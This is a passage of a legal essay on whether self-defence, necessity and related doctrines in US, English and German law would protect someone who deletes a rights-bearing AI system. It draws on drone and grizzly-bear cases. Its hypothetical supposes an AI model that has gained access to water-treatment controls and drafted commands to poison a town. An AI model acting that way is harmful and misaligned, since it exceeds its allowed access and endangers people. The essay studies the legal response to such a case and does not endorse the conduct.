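# Self-Defence and Necessity as Legal Grounds for Deleting a Dangerous AI System That Has Rights

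## What a person who deletes a rights-bearing AI system would have to justify

Self-defence and necessity are defences in criminal law. A person who pleads self-defence admits using force but claims a right to do so because someone was attacking her or somebody else. A person who pleads necessity admits breaking the law but claims that obeying it would have led to something worse; American lawyers also call this defence "choice of evils". Judges and legislators developed both defences for conflicts between human beings, with some additions for dangerous animals and objects. The lack of rules for artificial intelligence (AI) has not mattered so far, because destroying an AI system is not a crime against it, but it would matter if the system had a legal right to continue existing. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, name four prominent figures (Yoshua Bengio, Yuval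 Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark) who have recently worried that such rights would get in the way of shutting down a dangerous system.

In an invented case, a company runs an AI model that the law protects from destruction. An engineer learns from its logs that it has gained access to the controls of a water-treatment plant and drafted commands that would poison a town's supply. She believes the commands will go out within the hour. She erases the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), its saved state and every backup, so that nobody can ever run it again. Nobody in the town falls ill. Prosecutors charge her with destroying a protected system. They point out that the commands were only a draft and that she could have paused the model instead.

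### The law in late 2026

No prosecutor could bring that charge today. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), AI systems are not legal persons under US law, and nobody has settled whether they are products, services, platforms or something else. Their classification hardly matters for the engineer, because someone owns the machines and controls the files, so the law treats her act like the destruction of any other valuable data. If the company tells her to erase the model, she commits no crime. If she erases it against the company's wishes, the victim is whoever had the right to the data. She then risks a charge of damaging data or computers without authority, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the United States, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 in England or section 303a of the German Criminal Code.

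Several American states have passed laws to keep AI from gaining legal personhood. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which summarises research on these laws, defines legal personhood as the ability to bear legal rights and duties, which corporations have as well as human beings. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, when the dispute was mostly with environmentalists and animal-rights campaigners. North Dakota's ban became law in April 2023, as Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) reported, and Utah's followed in 2024. The most recent ban, Tennessee's, was introduced in 2025 and became law on 28 April 2026, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2025). The word "person" in Tennessee's code now excludes AI, software and machines of any type.

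AI Frontiers counts bills of this sort in twelve states since 2022, and many have stalled. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) lists no action on it after 21 April. In Ohio, Representative Thaddeus Claggett's House Bill 469 would bar AI systems from being spouses, company officers, property holders, employees or employers, according to WVXU's *AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn among bills* (2026). Claggett also chairs the committee that handles the state's AI bills, and he told reporters in November 2026 that none was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*. In *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, James (2026) reported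 in September that Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel was introducing a bill to prevent AI from being considered a person or used to avoid criminal liability.

These laws mainly bind judges, who might otherwise have recognised AI persons in their rulings, and a later legislature could repeal them. They also prohibit less than their titles suggest. The Utah Legislature (2024) barred governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, and defined personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or of any other kind of person. This rules out both human-like and corporate status, but it does not obviously rule out a statute that makes destroying certain AI systems a crime. The same law denies personhood to nonhuman animals, and Utah still punishes cruelty to them.

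Even if a state with no such ban recognised the model as a person, it would still need a new offence before it could try the engineer, because the law of homicide protects only human beings. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 draft by the American Law Institute from which many states have borrowed, defines criminal homicide as causing the death of "another human being", and a human being as a person "who has been born and is alive". English and German homicide law have the same limit. Courts are reluctant to read such laws more broadly. In *Keeler v. Superior Court* (1970), the California Supreme Court refused to treat a viable fetus as a "human being" under the state's murder statute, partly because a defendant must have fair warning of what the law forbids. The California legislature then added fetuses to the statute. German judges have even less freedom, because the constitution bars them from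 extending a crime by analogy.

Criminal-law scholars have written much more about robots as offenders than about robots as victims. The opening chapter of *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law* (Gless and Whalen-Bridge, eds., 2024) has only one paragraph on robots as victims. Its example is section 201 of the German Criminal Code, which punishes the secret recording of private speech. The chapter leaves open whether recording a robot would be an offence under this section, because the answer depends on whether advanced robots should have constitutional or other rights, and if so which. In a passage on sex robots, it also suggests that a future ban might rest on the robot's own dignity as well as on effects on people. According to the chapter, such developments are unlikely soon, because high intelligence alone is unlikely to create wide demand for robot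 rights while robots differ so plainly from people in body, social skill and emotional expression. This forecast concerns public opinion about machines with bodies, and the chapter gives no guidance on how a legislature might write an offence of deleting software.

### Three forms the right could take

A legislature has the power to make an AI system a person in the way that a company is a person. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, doubts that states should do this, but notes that temples in India and a river in New Zealand already have legal personality, and that different kinds of person can hold different rights. AI Frontiers describes the work of Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue that it could be useful to let advanced systems own property and make contracts, so that the law can hold them to account.

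Alexander and Simon think corporate-style personhood creates no difficulty about switching systems off, because the state creates corporate persons and may dissolve them at its discretion, so an off-switch already exists. This is true of the state, but the engineer has no such power. If a corporate AI system owned its own weights, she would have destroyed its property along with the system. She would still face a familiar kind of charge, and the existing defences can deal with it, because courts know how to weigh the loss of property against the loss of lives and have never treated the end of a company as a death.

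A legislature could instead protect AI systems without making them persons. Alexander and Simon note that many states have laws protecting the welfare of animals as sentient beings without regarding them as persons. A similar AI statute would not let the model sue or own anything, but wrongfully deleting it would wrong the model itself, and the company's consent would not be a defence. Officials might be able to order a deletion by administrative decision, which Chesterman observes is how authorities put down vicious dogs and take faulty vehicles out of service, without having to find the dog or the vehicle guilty. An official who deleted a model under such an order could rely on it, but the engineer acting alone at night, with only an hour to spare, would have no order to rely on.

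The most demanding form is natural personhood, the status that human beings have from birth and that states recognise but do not create. Alexander and Simon consider what would follow if some future AI systems had it. They suggest criteria including reasoning, autonomy, an identity that persists over time, perhaps sentience or consciousness, and moral alignment, meaning a firm tendency to act on appropriate moral principles and an ability to keep promises. They do not believe that today's systems qualify, but their working hypothesis is that a system that did would have a right to "continuity of existence", the counterpart of the human right to life, which would include protection from permanent deletion. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose both natural and corporate personhood for AI. They argue that present neural networks are unlikely to be conscious and that, even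 if frontier systems were, their swarm-like consciousness would be the wrong kind to ground personhood.

Under natural personhood, the engineer could argue, before raising any defence, that her act had no victim. If a natural AI person must be morally aligned, perhaps a model that plans to poison a town never was one. Alexander and Simon accept that systems nobody could align would probably not qualify. But the argument looks weak once a state has recognised the model, because Alexander and Simon also hold that personhood is a fact, which a state cannot undo by withdrawing its recognition. Human murderers do not stop being persons, and a right to exist would protect very little if it lapsed at the first sign of bad conduct.

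The person who deleted the system might do better to ask what exactly she destroyed. Alexander and Simon point out that a language model has one fixed architecture and billions of short-lived, overlapping instances running on different servers. A statute would have to specify which of these is the person. They think identity would be easier to certify in a robot whose hardware holds all its memory, does all its thinking and allows no backup.

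### Justification and excuse

If these arguments fail, she needs a defence in the strict sense. Lawyers divide defences into justifications and excuses. A justification makes the act lawful in the circumstances, while an excuse leaves it wrong but spares her punishment, usually because nobody could fairly have expected her to do better under such pressure.

The engineer goes free whether she has a justification or only an excuse, but the distinction affects what other people may do. Colleagues may lawfully help her if she has a justification. If she has only an excuse, her act remains an unlawful attack, and others may lawfully resist it. A security guard could then use reasonable force to stop her. If the model were a natural person, it might also have the right to lock her out of the servers.

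### What the defences require

Most versions of these defences contain some form of three tests. The imminence test requires that the harm be about to happen, though whether the law should require this is an old dispute. The lesser-means test rules out the defence where something milder would have worked. The proportionality test compares the harm done with the harm averted. The texts differ a good deal in how they combine these tests.

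| Provision | Whom or what the act may harm | Danger required | Limits on the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code, section 3.02 (choice of evils) | Anyone or anything | A harm or evil to oneself or another | Act necessary; harm avoided greater than the harm the offence exists to prevent; no sign that the legislature has settled the matter otherwise |
| Model Penal Code, section 3.04 (self-protection) | "Another person" | Unlawful force by that person "on the present occasion" | Force immediately necessary; deadly force only against death, serious injury, kidnapping or forced intercourse |
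| Model Penal Code, section 3.05 (protection of others) | The person who threatens a third person | As in section 3.04, but aimed at the third person | Third person would have a right to use the same force; intervention necessary |
| Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008, section 76 (England and Wales) | "A person" | The circumstances as the defendant believed them to be | Force reasonable, hence not disproportionate; more latitude for householders against intruders |
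| German Criminal Code, section 32 (self-defence) | The attacker | A present, unlawful attack on oneself or another | Act necessary to repel the attack; no general weighing of harms |
| German Criminal Code, section 34 (justifying necessity) | Anyone or anything | A present danger with no other way to avert it | Interest protected must substantially outweigh the interest harmed; act an appropriate means |
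| German Criminal Code, section 35 (excusing necessity) | Anyone or anything | A present danger to the life, limb or liberty of oneself, a relative or someone close, with no other way to avert it | Unavailable where one could expect the person to accept the danger, for instance because she caused it |
| German Civil Code, section 228 (defence against things) | Another's thing, if the thing is the source of the danger | A danger that the thing threatens | Damage necessary, and not out of proportion to the danger |

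In English law, section 76 clarifies the judge-made defence of self-defence and the statutory right to use reasonable force to prevent crime. It leaves necessity entirely to the judges.

The engineer may also have been wrong about the model, and legal systems treat such mistakes differently. Under the Model Penal Code, her belief that the act was necessary can support the defence, but if she was reckless or negligent in forming it, she loses the defence against any charge for which recklessness or negligence suffices. Under section 3.02 of the Code, her belief can establish that the act was necessary, but the court decides which of the two evils was greater. Many American states are stricter and require a reasonable belief. In England a genuine belief is enough even if it was unreasonable, although the more unreasonable it was, the less likely a jury is to accept that she held it. The German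 provisions require a real attack or danger, so someone who mistakenly imagines one has no justification. German courts will generally not convict her of an intentional offence, but they may convict her of a negligent one if the law provides for it.

### How the model's status selects the defence

If a statute protects the model but does not make it a person, the engineer cannot plead self-defence under the Model Penal Code, because section 3.04 covers force against another person who is using unlawful force. Section 3.05, on protecting others, would be the natural provision because she was trying to save the town and not herself, but it depends on section 3.04 and so fails too. Tennessee would reach the same result more directly, because its self-defence statute also concerns force against "another person", and since April 2026 no AI system can be a person anywhere in the state's code.

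Her remaining defence is choice of evils. She should do well on the weighing of harms, since few courts would rank a protected program above a town's drinking water. The condition about the legislature is harder to meet, because a statute that forbids deletion will probably provide for dangerous systems too, perhaps by requiring a judge's order, or by allowing anyone to pause a system in an emergency but nobody to erase it. A court could then hold that the legislature has already dealt with her situation and that section 3.02 gives her no further defence. Whether she can use the defence would therefore depend largely on how the offence is drafted.

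In England, section 76 would not help her either, since it concerns force against a person. The right to use force to prevent crime might not help, because a model that is not a person presumably commits no crimes. She would have to rely on any exceptions in the new statute or on the judge-made defence of necessity.

In Germany the prevailing view is that only human conduct can be an "attack". A dog that bites on its own initiative therefore does not attack anyone in the legal sense, but an owner who sets a dog on a passer-by does, using the dog as a weapon. If a criminal had directed the model to poison the water, he would be the attacker and section 32 would apply against him. If the model acted by itself, the engineer would rely on section 228 of the Civil Code. The technical obstacle is that section 228 concerns "things", which the Civil Code defines as physical objects, and a set of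 weights is data. But the ban on analogy in criminal law protects defendants, so a court may extend a defence by analogy. The Civil Code already applies the rules on things to animals, although it declares that animals are not things.

Section 228 would favour the person who deletes the system, because she would only have to show that the damage was not out of proportion to the danger. She would not have to show that what she saved was worth more than what she destroyed. Under section 34, the interest she protected must substantially outweigh the one she harmed. The tests differ because under section 228 the thing she destroys is the source of the danger, while under section 34 the loss may fall on someone who has nothing to do with it.

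If the law recognised the model as a natural person, the Model Penal Code's self-defence sections would on their face cover it, because the Code defines "person" to include "any natural person". The homicide sections still would not, because they use the term "human being". The engineer could then plead defence of others. She would not have to prove that the model was to blame, because the Code's definition of unlawful force includes force from someone who lacks intent or mental capacity. She would have to persuade the court that commands to a dosing pump are "force" and that erasing the model was immediately necessary while those commands were still a draft. If she failed to show immediate necessity and pleaded choice of evils instead, the prosecution would reply that the Code has specific rules for defensive force and that she cannot avoid their conditions by relying on a general defence.

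The Code's special limits on deadly force might not apply to a person who deletes an AI system. The Code defines deadly force by the risk of "death or serious bodily injury", and deleting a model causes neither in the ordinary sense. Unless the legislature amended this definition, a rights-bearing AI system would have less protection than a human attacker.

German law produces the strangest result, because it could leave the engineer freer to destroy a model with the fullest rights than one that the law protects as it protects a dog. The chapter in Gless and Whalen-Bridge's volume treats whether an "unlawful attack" must come from a human as the crucial question about self-defence against robots, but leaves it unanswered. If a court decided that an AI person can attack, section 32 would apply, and the chapter notes that German self-defence has no proportionality test. The engineer could then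 destroy the model without weighing its existence against the interests she was protecting, provided that the attack was present and nothing milder would have stopped it.

If the court instead finds no attack, either because only humans can attack or because the draft commands were not yet an attack, the engineer would have to rely on section 34. German courts do not let a greater number of lives outweigh a smaller one, so if they treated an AI person's existence as equal to a human life, the size of the town's population would not justify the deletion. Many German scholars would relax this rule when the danger comes from the person harmed, by reading the idea behind section 228 into section 34, but this is contested. Section 35 could still excuse the engineer, but it covers only dangers to oneself, relatives and people one is close to. She might therefore go free if her daughter lived in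 the town, but not if she saved only strangers.

### Who has to prove it

In most of these legal systems, the engineer does not have to prove her defence. Under the Model Penal Code and English law, she must point to some evidence that supports it, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. In Germany, judges must investigate the facts themselves, and any remaining doubt counts in the defendant's favour. American states may depart from the Code. In *Martin v. Ohio* (1987), the US Supreme Court allowed Ohio to make defendants prove self-defence, a rule Ohio has since dropped. Some states still require defendants to prove necessity.

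Whoever bears the burden of proof, the engineer has made the facts harder to establish by deleting the model. The court can read the logs and the draft commands, but nobody can run the model again to find out whether it would have sent the commands.

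## Drones and grizzly bears: defence against a machine and against a protected animal

Courts have never heard a case like the engineer's, but they have heard cases about people who shot drones or grizzly bears. The law protects a drone only as somebody's property. Nobody owns a wild grizzly, yet killing one in the 48 contiguous American states is a federal offence, even to stop it from eating a farmer's sheep. An AI system with rights would be a machine like the drone, but like the bear it would have a protection that no owner could waive.

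### The value of the machine

In *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones*, the American legal scholars Froomkin and Colangelo (2015) asked what people may do to a robot that threatens, or seems to threaten, their life, property or privacy. They considered whether a landowner may shoot down a trespassing drone or keep a trespassing driverless car as security for the damage it did, and how hard an office worker may shove a robot that rolls over her foot. They thought it obvious in most cases that people may use force against a robot that physically attacks them, so they concentrated on trespass and suspected spying. In a guest post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, they explained that their paper was more about civil remedies than criminal law. It therefore deals mainly with who pays for the broken robot, and less with the engineer's question of whether she has committed a crime.

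Froomkin described the basic test in an interview, GE's *Robot Law Preventing Serious and Subtle Threats*. Self-defence here is an answer to the owner's claim for damage. The defender has to judge in a split second, as well as a normal person could, what the machine is worth and how much harm it might do. She may damage it only if that harm is at least close to the machine's value. Froomkin pointed out that, oddly, the fancier a drone looks, the less right people have to damage it.

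This proportionality test measures both sides in money, or in something roughly convertible into money. It would not work well for a machine with a right to continued existence. A defender can guess a drone's price from its appearance, but a protected model and an unprotected one might run on identical servers, and an engineer would need a register or a label to tell which one the law ranked above property. If the law ranked the protected model's existence nearly as high as a human life, the same test would let her delete it to stop a poisoning but probably not to stop a theft.

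The defender may also misjudge the harm. Froomkin and Colangelo presented an early draft at a 2014 conference, and the organisers' summary, We Robot's *A. Michael Froomkin and Zak Colangelo on “Self-Defense Against Robots”*, mentions seven problems in current law. All seven involve uncertainty, usually about what a robot can or will do. Froomkin and Colangelo proposed to reduce the danger, for instance by banning armed robots, or to require clearer notice of what each robot can do. They wanted drones to carry markings so that people would not mistake a harmless one for a spy. They also argued that people should have quite broad freedom to defend their privacy themselves.

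Both remedies have counterparts for AI models. A regulator could forbid developers to connect a model to dangerous equipment, such as a water plant's pumps, and could require a public list of the systems the model can reach. The list would help the engineer decide and help a court judge her decision, but she could learn from it only what the model could do, not what it would do. A drone pilot's neighbour can ask him what he is filming, whereas an autonomous model may have no human operator to ask. Even its developers may not know what it will do next.

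Froomkin and Colangelo ended the draft by considering what the law on self-defence against robots might imply about a robot's right not to be harmed. Existing law gives the robot very little protection, because every limit on the defender comes from the owner's interest in the machine.

### Two men who shot down drones

On 28 November 2014, Eric Joe was flying a home-made six-rotor drone while visiting his parents in Modesto, California. After about three minutes, a shotgun blast brought it down. According to Lowering the Bar's *Man Ordered to Pay for Shooting Down Trespassing Drone* (2015), the neighbour, Brett McBay, had told his son to shoot. But according to Quartz's *Shooting down drones in the US will cost you, rules court*, McBay said in an email to a news site that he fired the shot himself because he believed the drone was photographing his three children. Joe had already told him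 that it carried no camera.

The two men also disagreed about where the drone had been. McBay said it was over his land, but Joe produced GPS data that put it over his parents' walnut orchard, as BBC's *Court decides wrangle over shot-down drone* reported. The small-claims court ordered McBay to pay $850, finding in a one-sentence ruling that he had acted unreasonably whether or not the drone was over his property. Froomkin thought the location mattered. In his view, a person who shoots a drone that is not over his own land should pay for it, and the case is harder when the drone is over his land.

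In Kentucky the following summer, William Merideth fired three times at David Boggs's drone and destroyed it. Merideth said it had come within ten feet of his home, according to The Washington Times (2016). Boggs said it was about 200 feet up and denied recording anything, the trade site Unmanned Aerial reported. Police arrested Merideth for criminal mischief, but a local judge, Rebecca Ward, dismissed the charges. According to DroneLife, she called the flight an invasion of privacy and said Merideth "had the right to shoot".

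Boggs then tried to change the drone's legal status in federal court. He asked for a declaration that a drone is an "aircraft" under federal law and that landowners may not shoot at drones in national airspace, and he claimed $1,500 in damages, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge tosses suit against property owner who shot down hovering drone*. The judge dismissed the case in March 2017 without deciding any of this. *Boggs v. Merideth Crashes On Lack of Jurisdiction* explains that he considered it an ordinary damage claim under Kentucky law, with federal aviation rules at most a side issue. The ruling left open many questions about trespass from the air, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *In a Victory for the “Drone Slayer,” Federal Judge Rejects Pilot’s Attempt* (2017).

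These rulings carry little weight, because neither a small-claims order nor a local judge's dismissal binds other courts. They may not conflict, since McBay lost a civil claim while Merideth had a criminal charge dismissed, and a person can be innocent of a crime and still owe the owner for the damage. In Stanford CIS's *Can you shoot down a drone on your land?*, the law professor Ryan Calo says that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, generally discourages people from taking matters into their own hands. He thinks a person who destroys a drone would probably need to show a physical threat to herself, somebody else or perhaps her property. On that view the engineer has a better case than either man, because she feared being poisoned rather than photographed.

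If Joe was telling the truth about the camera, McBay was mistaken. The one-sentence order leaves open whether an honest but more reasonable mistake would have helped him. Federal judges have discussed this question at much greater length in cases about bears.

### The Endangered Species Act

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 and its regulations forbid anyone to "take" a grizzly bear, which includes killing, wounding, trapping, capturing or harassing it. In 1978, after prosecutors charged an elderly couple who had killed a grizzly that threatened them, Congress added a defence for anyone who acted on a "good faith belief" that he was protecting himself or anyone else from bodily harm by a protected animal. Without this defence, a person who kills a grizzly faces up to six months in prison and a fine of up to $25,000.

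The Act is a useful model for a statute on AI because it protects a non-human from killing and has its own rule for dangerous encounters. However, it aims to conserve species and gives an individual bear no right to stay alive. In the 1980s the regulations allowed sport hunting of grizzlies in part of Montana until 25 bears had been killed there in a year, counting those killed for any reason. A legislature that believed each AI system had a right to exist could hardly allow a set number to be deleted each year. It might also want a stricter defence than the one Congress thought suitable for bears.

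### Defending sheep

Richard Christy grazed 1,700 sheep on leased land beside Glacier National Park in Montana, and in July 1982 bears began attacking them every night. His herder lit fires and fired shots into the air, with limited success, and a federal trapper set snares. By 9 July the bears had killed about twenty sheep, worth at least $1,200. That evening, while the trapper was with him, Christy saw a grizzly moving toward the flock and shot it from between 60 and 100 yards away. The trapper's later attempts to catch the bears failed, and Christy gave up the lease after losing 84 sheep. The Department of the Interior imposed a civil penalty of $3,000, which an administrative judge reduced to $2,500.

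In *Christy v. Hodel* (1988), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Montana and other western states, rejected Christy's argument that the Constitution gave him a right to defend his property. The judges noted that the Act allows people to kill a protected animal in defence of a person but does not mention property. They thought the rule against killing bears to protect property was reasonable, because owners could still put up fences or drive bears away harmlessly, and officials could kill a "nuisance bear" if they had failed to capture it alive. They also held that the government did not owe Christy compensation for the sheep, because it neither owned nor controlled the bears.

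In 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case, over a dissent by Justice Byron White. He was less sure that owners had adequate means left to protect their property, since the Act prohibits even harassing or pursuing a bear. White suggested that forbidding a man to resist the loss of his property may be equivalent to taking it from him. He compared this to a law that barred grocers from chasing people who took food without paying.

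Christy had a stronger claim than most defendants to have run out of options. He had tried milder methods and called in an official, who could not stop the attacks either. This did not help him, because Congress had limited the defence to protecting people. An AI statute with the same wording would protect an engineer who deleted a model to prevent a poisoning, but not one who deleted it to stop it emptying customers' bank accounts or wiping a company's records. AI systems could easily do enormous damage to property without injuring anyone.

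A legislature might still choose the narrower defence, for the reasons that persuaded the court in *Christy*, but it would then have to make sure that the alternatives worked. Officials may need days to trap a bear, but a model can finish a theft in minutes, so someone would need the power to cut its network access at once. White's point about harassment also applies, because an AI statute that copied the Act's broad definition of "taking" would forbid capture as well as killing, and pausing a model might itself become an offence.

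The ruling on compensation would apply less easily to AI. The court did not make the government pay because nobody controls a wild bear, but a company that runs an AI model does control the machines the model runs on. Victims who were not allowed to delete the model would therefore have a good reason to seek compensation from the company.

### The burden of proof

Paul Clavette killed a grizzly at a campsite near Big Sky, Montana, in September 1995. In *United States v. Clavette* (1998), the Ninth Circuit held that because he had presented some evidence of self-defence, the government had to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. When Clavette asked two bowhunters who stopped by the campsite what would happen to someone who shot a grizzly, they told him that such a person had better be ready to prove self-defence, which was too pessimistic for a criminal case.

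The government succeeded. Clavette first told investigators that a single bear had circled his camp and that he had shot it from 40 to 75 yards away. At trial he and his wife described two bears, one of which had charged straight at him. A wildlife laboratory supervisor who had examined the carcass testified that all the entry wounds were in the rear of the body, where one would not expect them if the bear had been charging. The court upheld the conviction.

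When the government seeks only a civil penalty, the Act requires the defendant to prove the defence "by a preponderance of the evidence", meaning that it is more likely true than not. In *Shuler v. Babbitt* (1998), the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana applied this standard to John Shuler, a rancher who had wounded a grizzly among his sheep one night and gone out the next morning to look for it. The bear came at him and he killed it. An administrative board held that he had provoked the conflict by looking for the bear, but the court disagreed because he had only wanted to find out whether a wounded animal was endangering the neighbourhood.

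The burden of proof for self-defence in criminal cases is less settled than *Clavette* suggests. In *United States v. Charette* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that a defendant who claims to have had a permit must prove it. The court noted that earlier decisions had described the burden for self-defence in different ways, but it did not resolve the question because neither side had argued it.

### Honest but unreasonable fear

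Dan Wallen lived in Ferndale, Montana, where three young grizzlies had been raiding chicken coops without showing aggression toward people. On 27 May 2014 he found most of his chickens dead. The bears came back that evening while his children were playing outside, and at one point chased chickens within 100 feet of his daughter. Wallen drove the bears off twice with his truck. When they returned a third time, he shot all three with an old .22 rifle.

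Wallen's account kept changing. On the night of the shooting he mentioned one bear, which he said had been walking away. The next day he admitted shooting at all three. The day after that, he said two of them had rushed toward him while his family was outside. At trial he said two bears had come within about 15 feet of him and the third had run at him a little later. An investigator had measured the distance as roughly 40 yards. The magistrate judge found that Wallen had no objectively reasonable belief that he was protecting anyone, convicted him, and sentenced him to three years' probation and $15,000 in restitution.

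In *United States v. Wallen* (2017), the Ninth Circuit threw out the conviction because the magistrate had applied the wrong test. Ordinary American self-defence law requires a reasonable belief, and the court cited statutes from 26 states to show this. But Congress wrote "good faith belief" in this Act, and courts normally take that phrase to mean what the defendant actually believed. Wallen therefore had a defence if he truly believed he needed to shoot, even if the belief was unreasonable. The Ninth Circuit Blog's *Case o' The Week* (2017) remarked that a sincere belief is now a sufficient defence for shooting a grizzly, while a person accused of assaulting a human being under federal law needs a reasonable one, and it blamed Congress for the difference.

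The judges did not think this rule would protect everyone who claimed to be afraid. They imagined a man who shoots all the endangered animals in a zoo and says he thought they would otherwise have escaped and attacked him. As in English law, a court may treat an unreasonable story as a sign that he is lying. It may also consider how immediate the threat was and how much force he used.

The same magistrate convicted Wallen again, this time because his four different accounts of the shooting showed that he had not believed he was in danger. The Ninth Circuit reversed this conviction too, in *United States v. Dan Wallen* (2021). It held that the evidence was sufficient to convict him, but that the magistrate should have considered other evidence of what Wallen had believed, such as his wife's impressions, as well as his lack of credibility. More than six years after the shooting, the government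 still had no conviction that had survived appeal.

### Choices for a law on AI systems

If a legislature copied the bear defence and accepted any honest belief, it would help the frightened engineer who misread a log, but it would help a fanatic even more. The judges in *Wallen* could treat an unreasonable belief as a sign of lying, because hardly anybody sincerely believes that zoo animals are about to break out and kill him. That inference would fail for AI, since many people sincerely believe that advanced AI may kill everyone. Someone who had published this view for years could destroy every protected system in a data centre and easily prove that his belief was sincere. A more extreme belief might be even better documented.

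A requirement of reasonable belief would deny the fanatic a defence, and it seems the better choice if the deleted system had a right of its own. Supporters of an honest-belief test can reply that England applies it even to force against human beings, so the test does not imply that the victim counts for little. They can also say that an engineer with an hour to decide should not go to prison for poor judgement. A legislature could meet this second point by making her guilty of a lesser offence when her belief was honest but careless, much as the Model Penal Code does.

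The burden of proof should depend partly on this choice. If honest belief is enough and prosecutors have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt, they will struggle, as they did against Wallen. They would struggle more against someone who had deleted the system, because deletion would leave nothing like the bear carcass that the laboratory examined in Clavette's case. The Act's division between criminal and civil cases offers a compromise. Prosecutors could carry the burden when they seek prison, while an engineer who faced only a fine or the loss of a licence would have to show that her defence was more likely true than not.

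A duty to report would also help. The bear regulation quoted in *Charette* allows people to kill a grizzly in self-defence but requires them to report it within five days. Brian Charette buried his bear and told no one in authority, because he "did not want to go through the hassle". Investigators heard about it seven months later and could not find the carcass. The statute contains no such deadline, and the Ninth Circuit expressed no opinion on whether a person who misses it loses the defence. An AI statute could settle that question by making the defence depend on reporting the deletion promptly and keeping the logs.

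It should also address provocation. Safety testers deliberately put models into situations that might bring out dangerous behaviour. If a tester induced a protected model to threaten someone and then deleted it because of the threat, prosecutors could argue, as the board did against Shuler, that the tester had created the danger. The court's answer in *Shuler* would help a tester who was only trying to find out whether the model was safe, but not one who wanted an excuse to delete it.

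### What the defender can see

All these rules are easier to apply to a bear than to an AI model, because bears are visible and familiar. Wallen could see how far away the animals were and which way they were running, and a judge could check his story against the distances and the bullet holes. Ferndale's residents had watched these three bears for weeks, and a state specialist knew how bears of their kind behaved.

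The engineer sees only text. Draft commands to poison a town could be the first step of an attack or the model's answer to an exercise a colleague set. She cannot see the model's intentions, if it has any, and may have to infer them from records she only half understands or from statistics about similar models. A drone falls somewhere in between, since McBay could see the machine but not whether it carried a camera.

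Her trial might be simpler than Wallen's in one respect. If she kept the logs, a court could use them to establish what she had read and when, and so check her account of what she believed without relying on her memory. Deciding whether the belief was reasonable would be harder. Most jurors can imagine meeting a grizzly in the yard at dusk, but few know what a sensible person would conclude from a model's logs, so they would have to depend on expert witnesses, who might disagree.

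## Killing the innocent to save others: the conjoined twins and the hijacked airliner

A charging grizzly is blameless, but this did not matter in Wallen's case because the Endangered Species Act gives a bear no rights of its own. Deleting an AI system that has rights could violate them, and the system might be just as blameless as the bear, since other people chose the training that made it misaligned. An engineer who deleted it to save a town would then have destroyed one innocent being to save others, and English judges have been very reluctant to accept necessity as a defence for that.

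### The lifeboat

In July 1884 the crew of an English yacht, three men and a boy, were drifting in an open boat after a storm. According to E-Law Resources' *R v Dudley and Stephens (1884) 14 QBD 273*, they had gone seven days without food and five without water. Thomas Dudley and Edwin Stephens wanted to draw straws to decide whom to kill, but the third man did not agree. Dudley and Stephens then killed the boy, Richard Parker, because he was close to death and had no family. All three men fed on his body until a ship rescued them four days later.

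The jury found that the men would probably have died if they had not eaten Parker, and that he would probably have died before them. The jurors did not know whether this made the killing murder, so they left the question to the judges. In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884), five judges of the Queen's Bench Division held that the killing was murder.

Lord Coleridge, who gave the judgment, found that where the older authorities had accepted necessity as a reason for killing, they meant self-defence. He quoted the seventeenth-century judge Sir Matthew Hale, who thought that a man whose attacker threatens to kill him unless he kills an innocent bystander should die rather than do it, although he may kill the attacker. Francis Bacon had written that a shipwrecked man may push another off a plank to save himself. Coleridge replied that if Bacon meant that people may generally save themselves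 by killing an innocent neighbour, this was not the law.

Coleridge also doubted that anyone could apply such a defence fairly. He asked who would judge the necessity and whether they would compare the value of lives by strength, intellect or some other measure. The person who stood to gain would decide. In the boat, the men had chosen the youngest and weakest, though killing him was no more necessary than killing one of themselves. Coleridge feared that criminals would hide behind the defence. He admitted that judges often set standards they could not meet themselves, but he thought mercy was a matter for the Crown. The Crown commuted Dudley and Stephens's death sentences to six months in prison.

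Some of these objections do not apply to the engineer. She gains nothing from the deletion unless she drinks the town's water. She picked the model because it had drafted the commands, not because it was weak, whereas Parker had threatened nobody. Still, she judged the necessity herself, and weighing the model's existence against human lives is harder than comparing one sailor with another. Coleridge noted that luck could have made Parker's death unnecessary, since a ship might have found the boat the next day. The deletion might also have been unnecessary, since the model might never have sent its commands.

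### The conjoined twins

In 2000, English judges had to consider a victim who was as innocent as Parker but was also the source of the danger. Jodie and Mary, as the court called them, were twin girls joined at the pelvis. Each had her own brain, heart, lungs and limbs, but Mary's heart and lungs could not keep her alive. She lived on the oxygenated blood that Jodie's heart pumped to her through a shared artery. The strain would eventually make Jodie's heart fail, and doctors expected both girls to die within three to six months, or perhaps a little later. If surgeons separated them, Mary would die within minutes, but Jodie would probably have a fairly normal life. Their parents, devout Roman Catholics, would not agree to kill one child to save the other. The hospital in Manchester asked a court whether it could operate anyway.

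The first judge allowed the operation, reasoning that it only withdrew Mary's blood supply, much as courts had let doctors stop feeding certain patients. In *Re A (Conjoined Twins)* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld his decision but rejected this reasoning, because cutting an artery is an act and would be murder unless the surgeons had a defence. The three judges found the operation lawful for partly different reasons.

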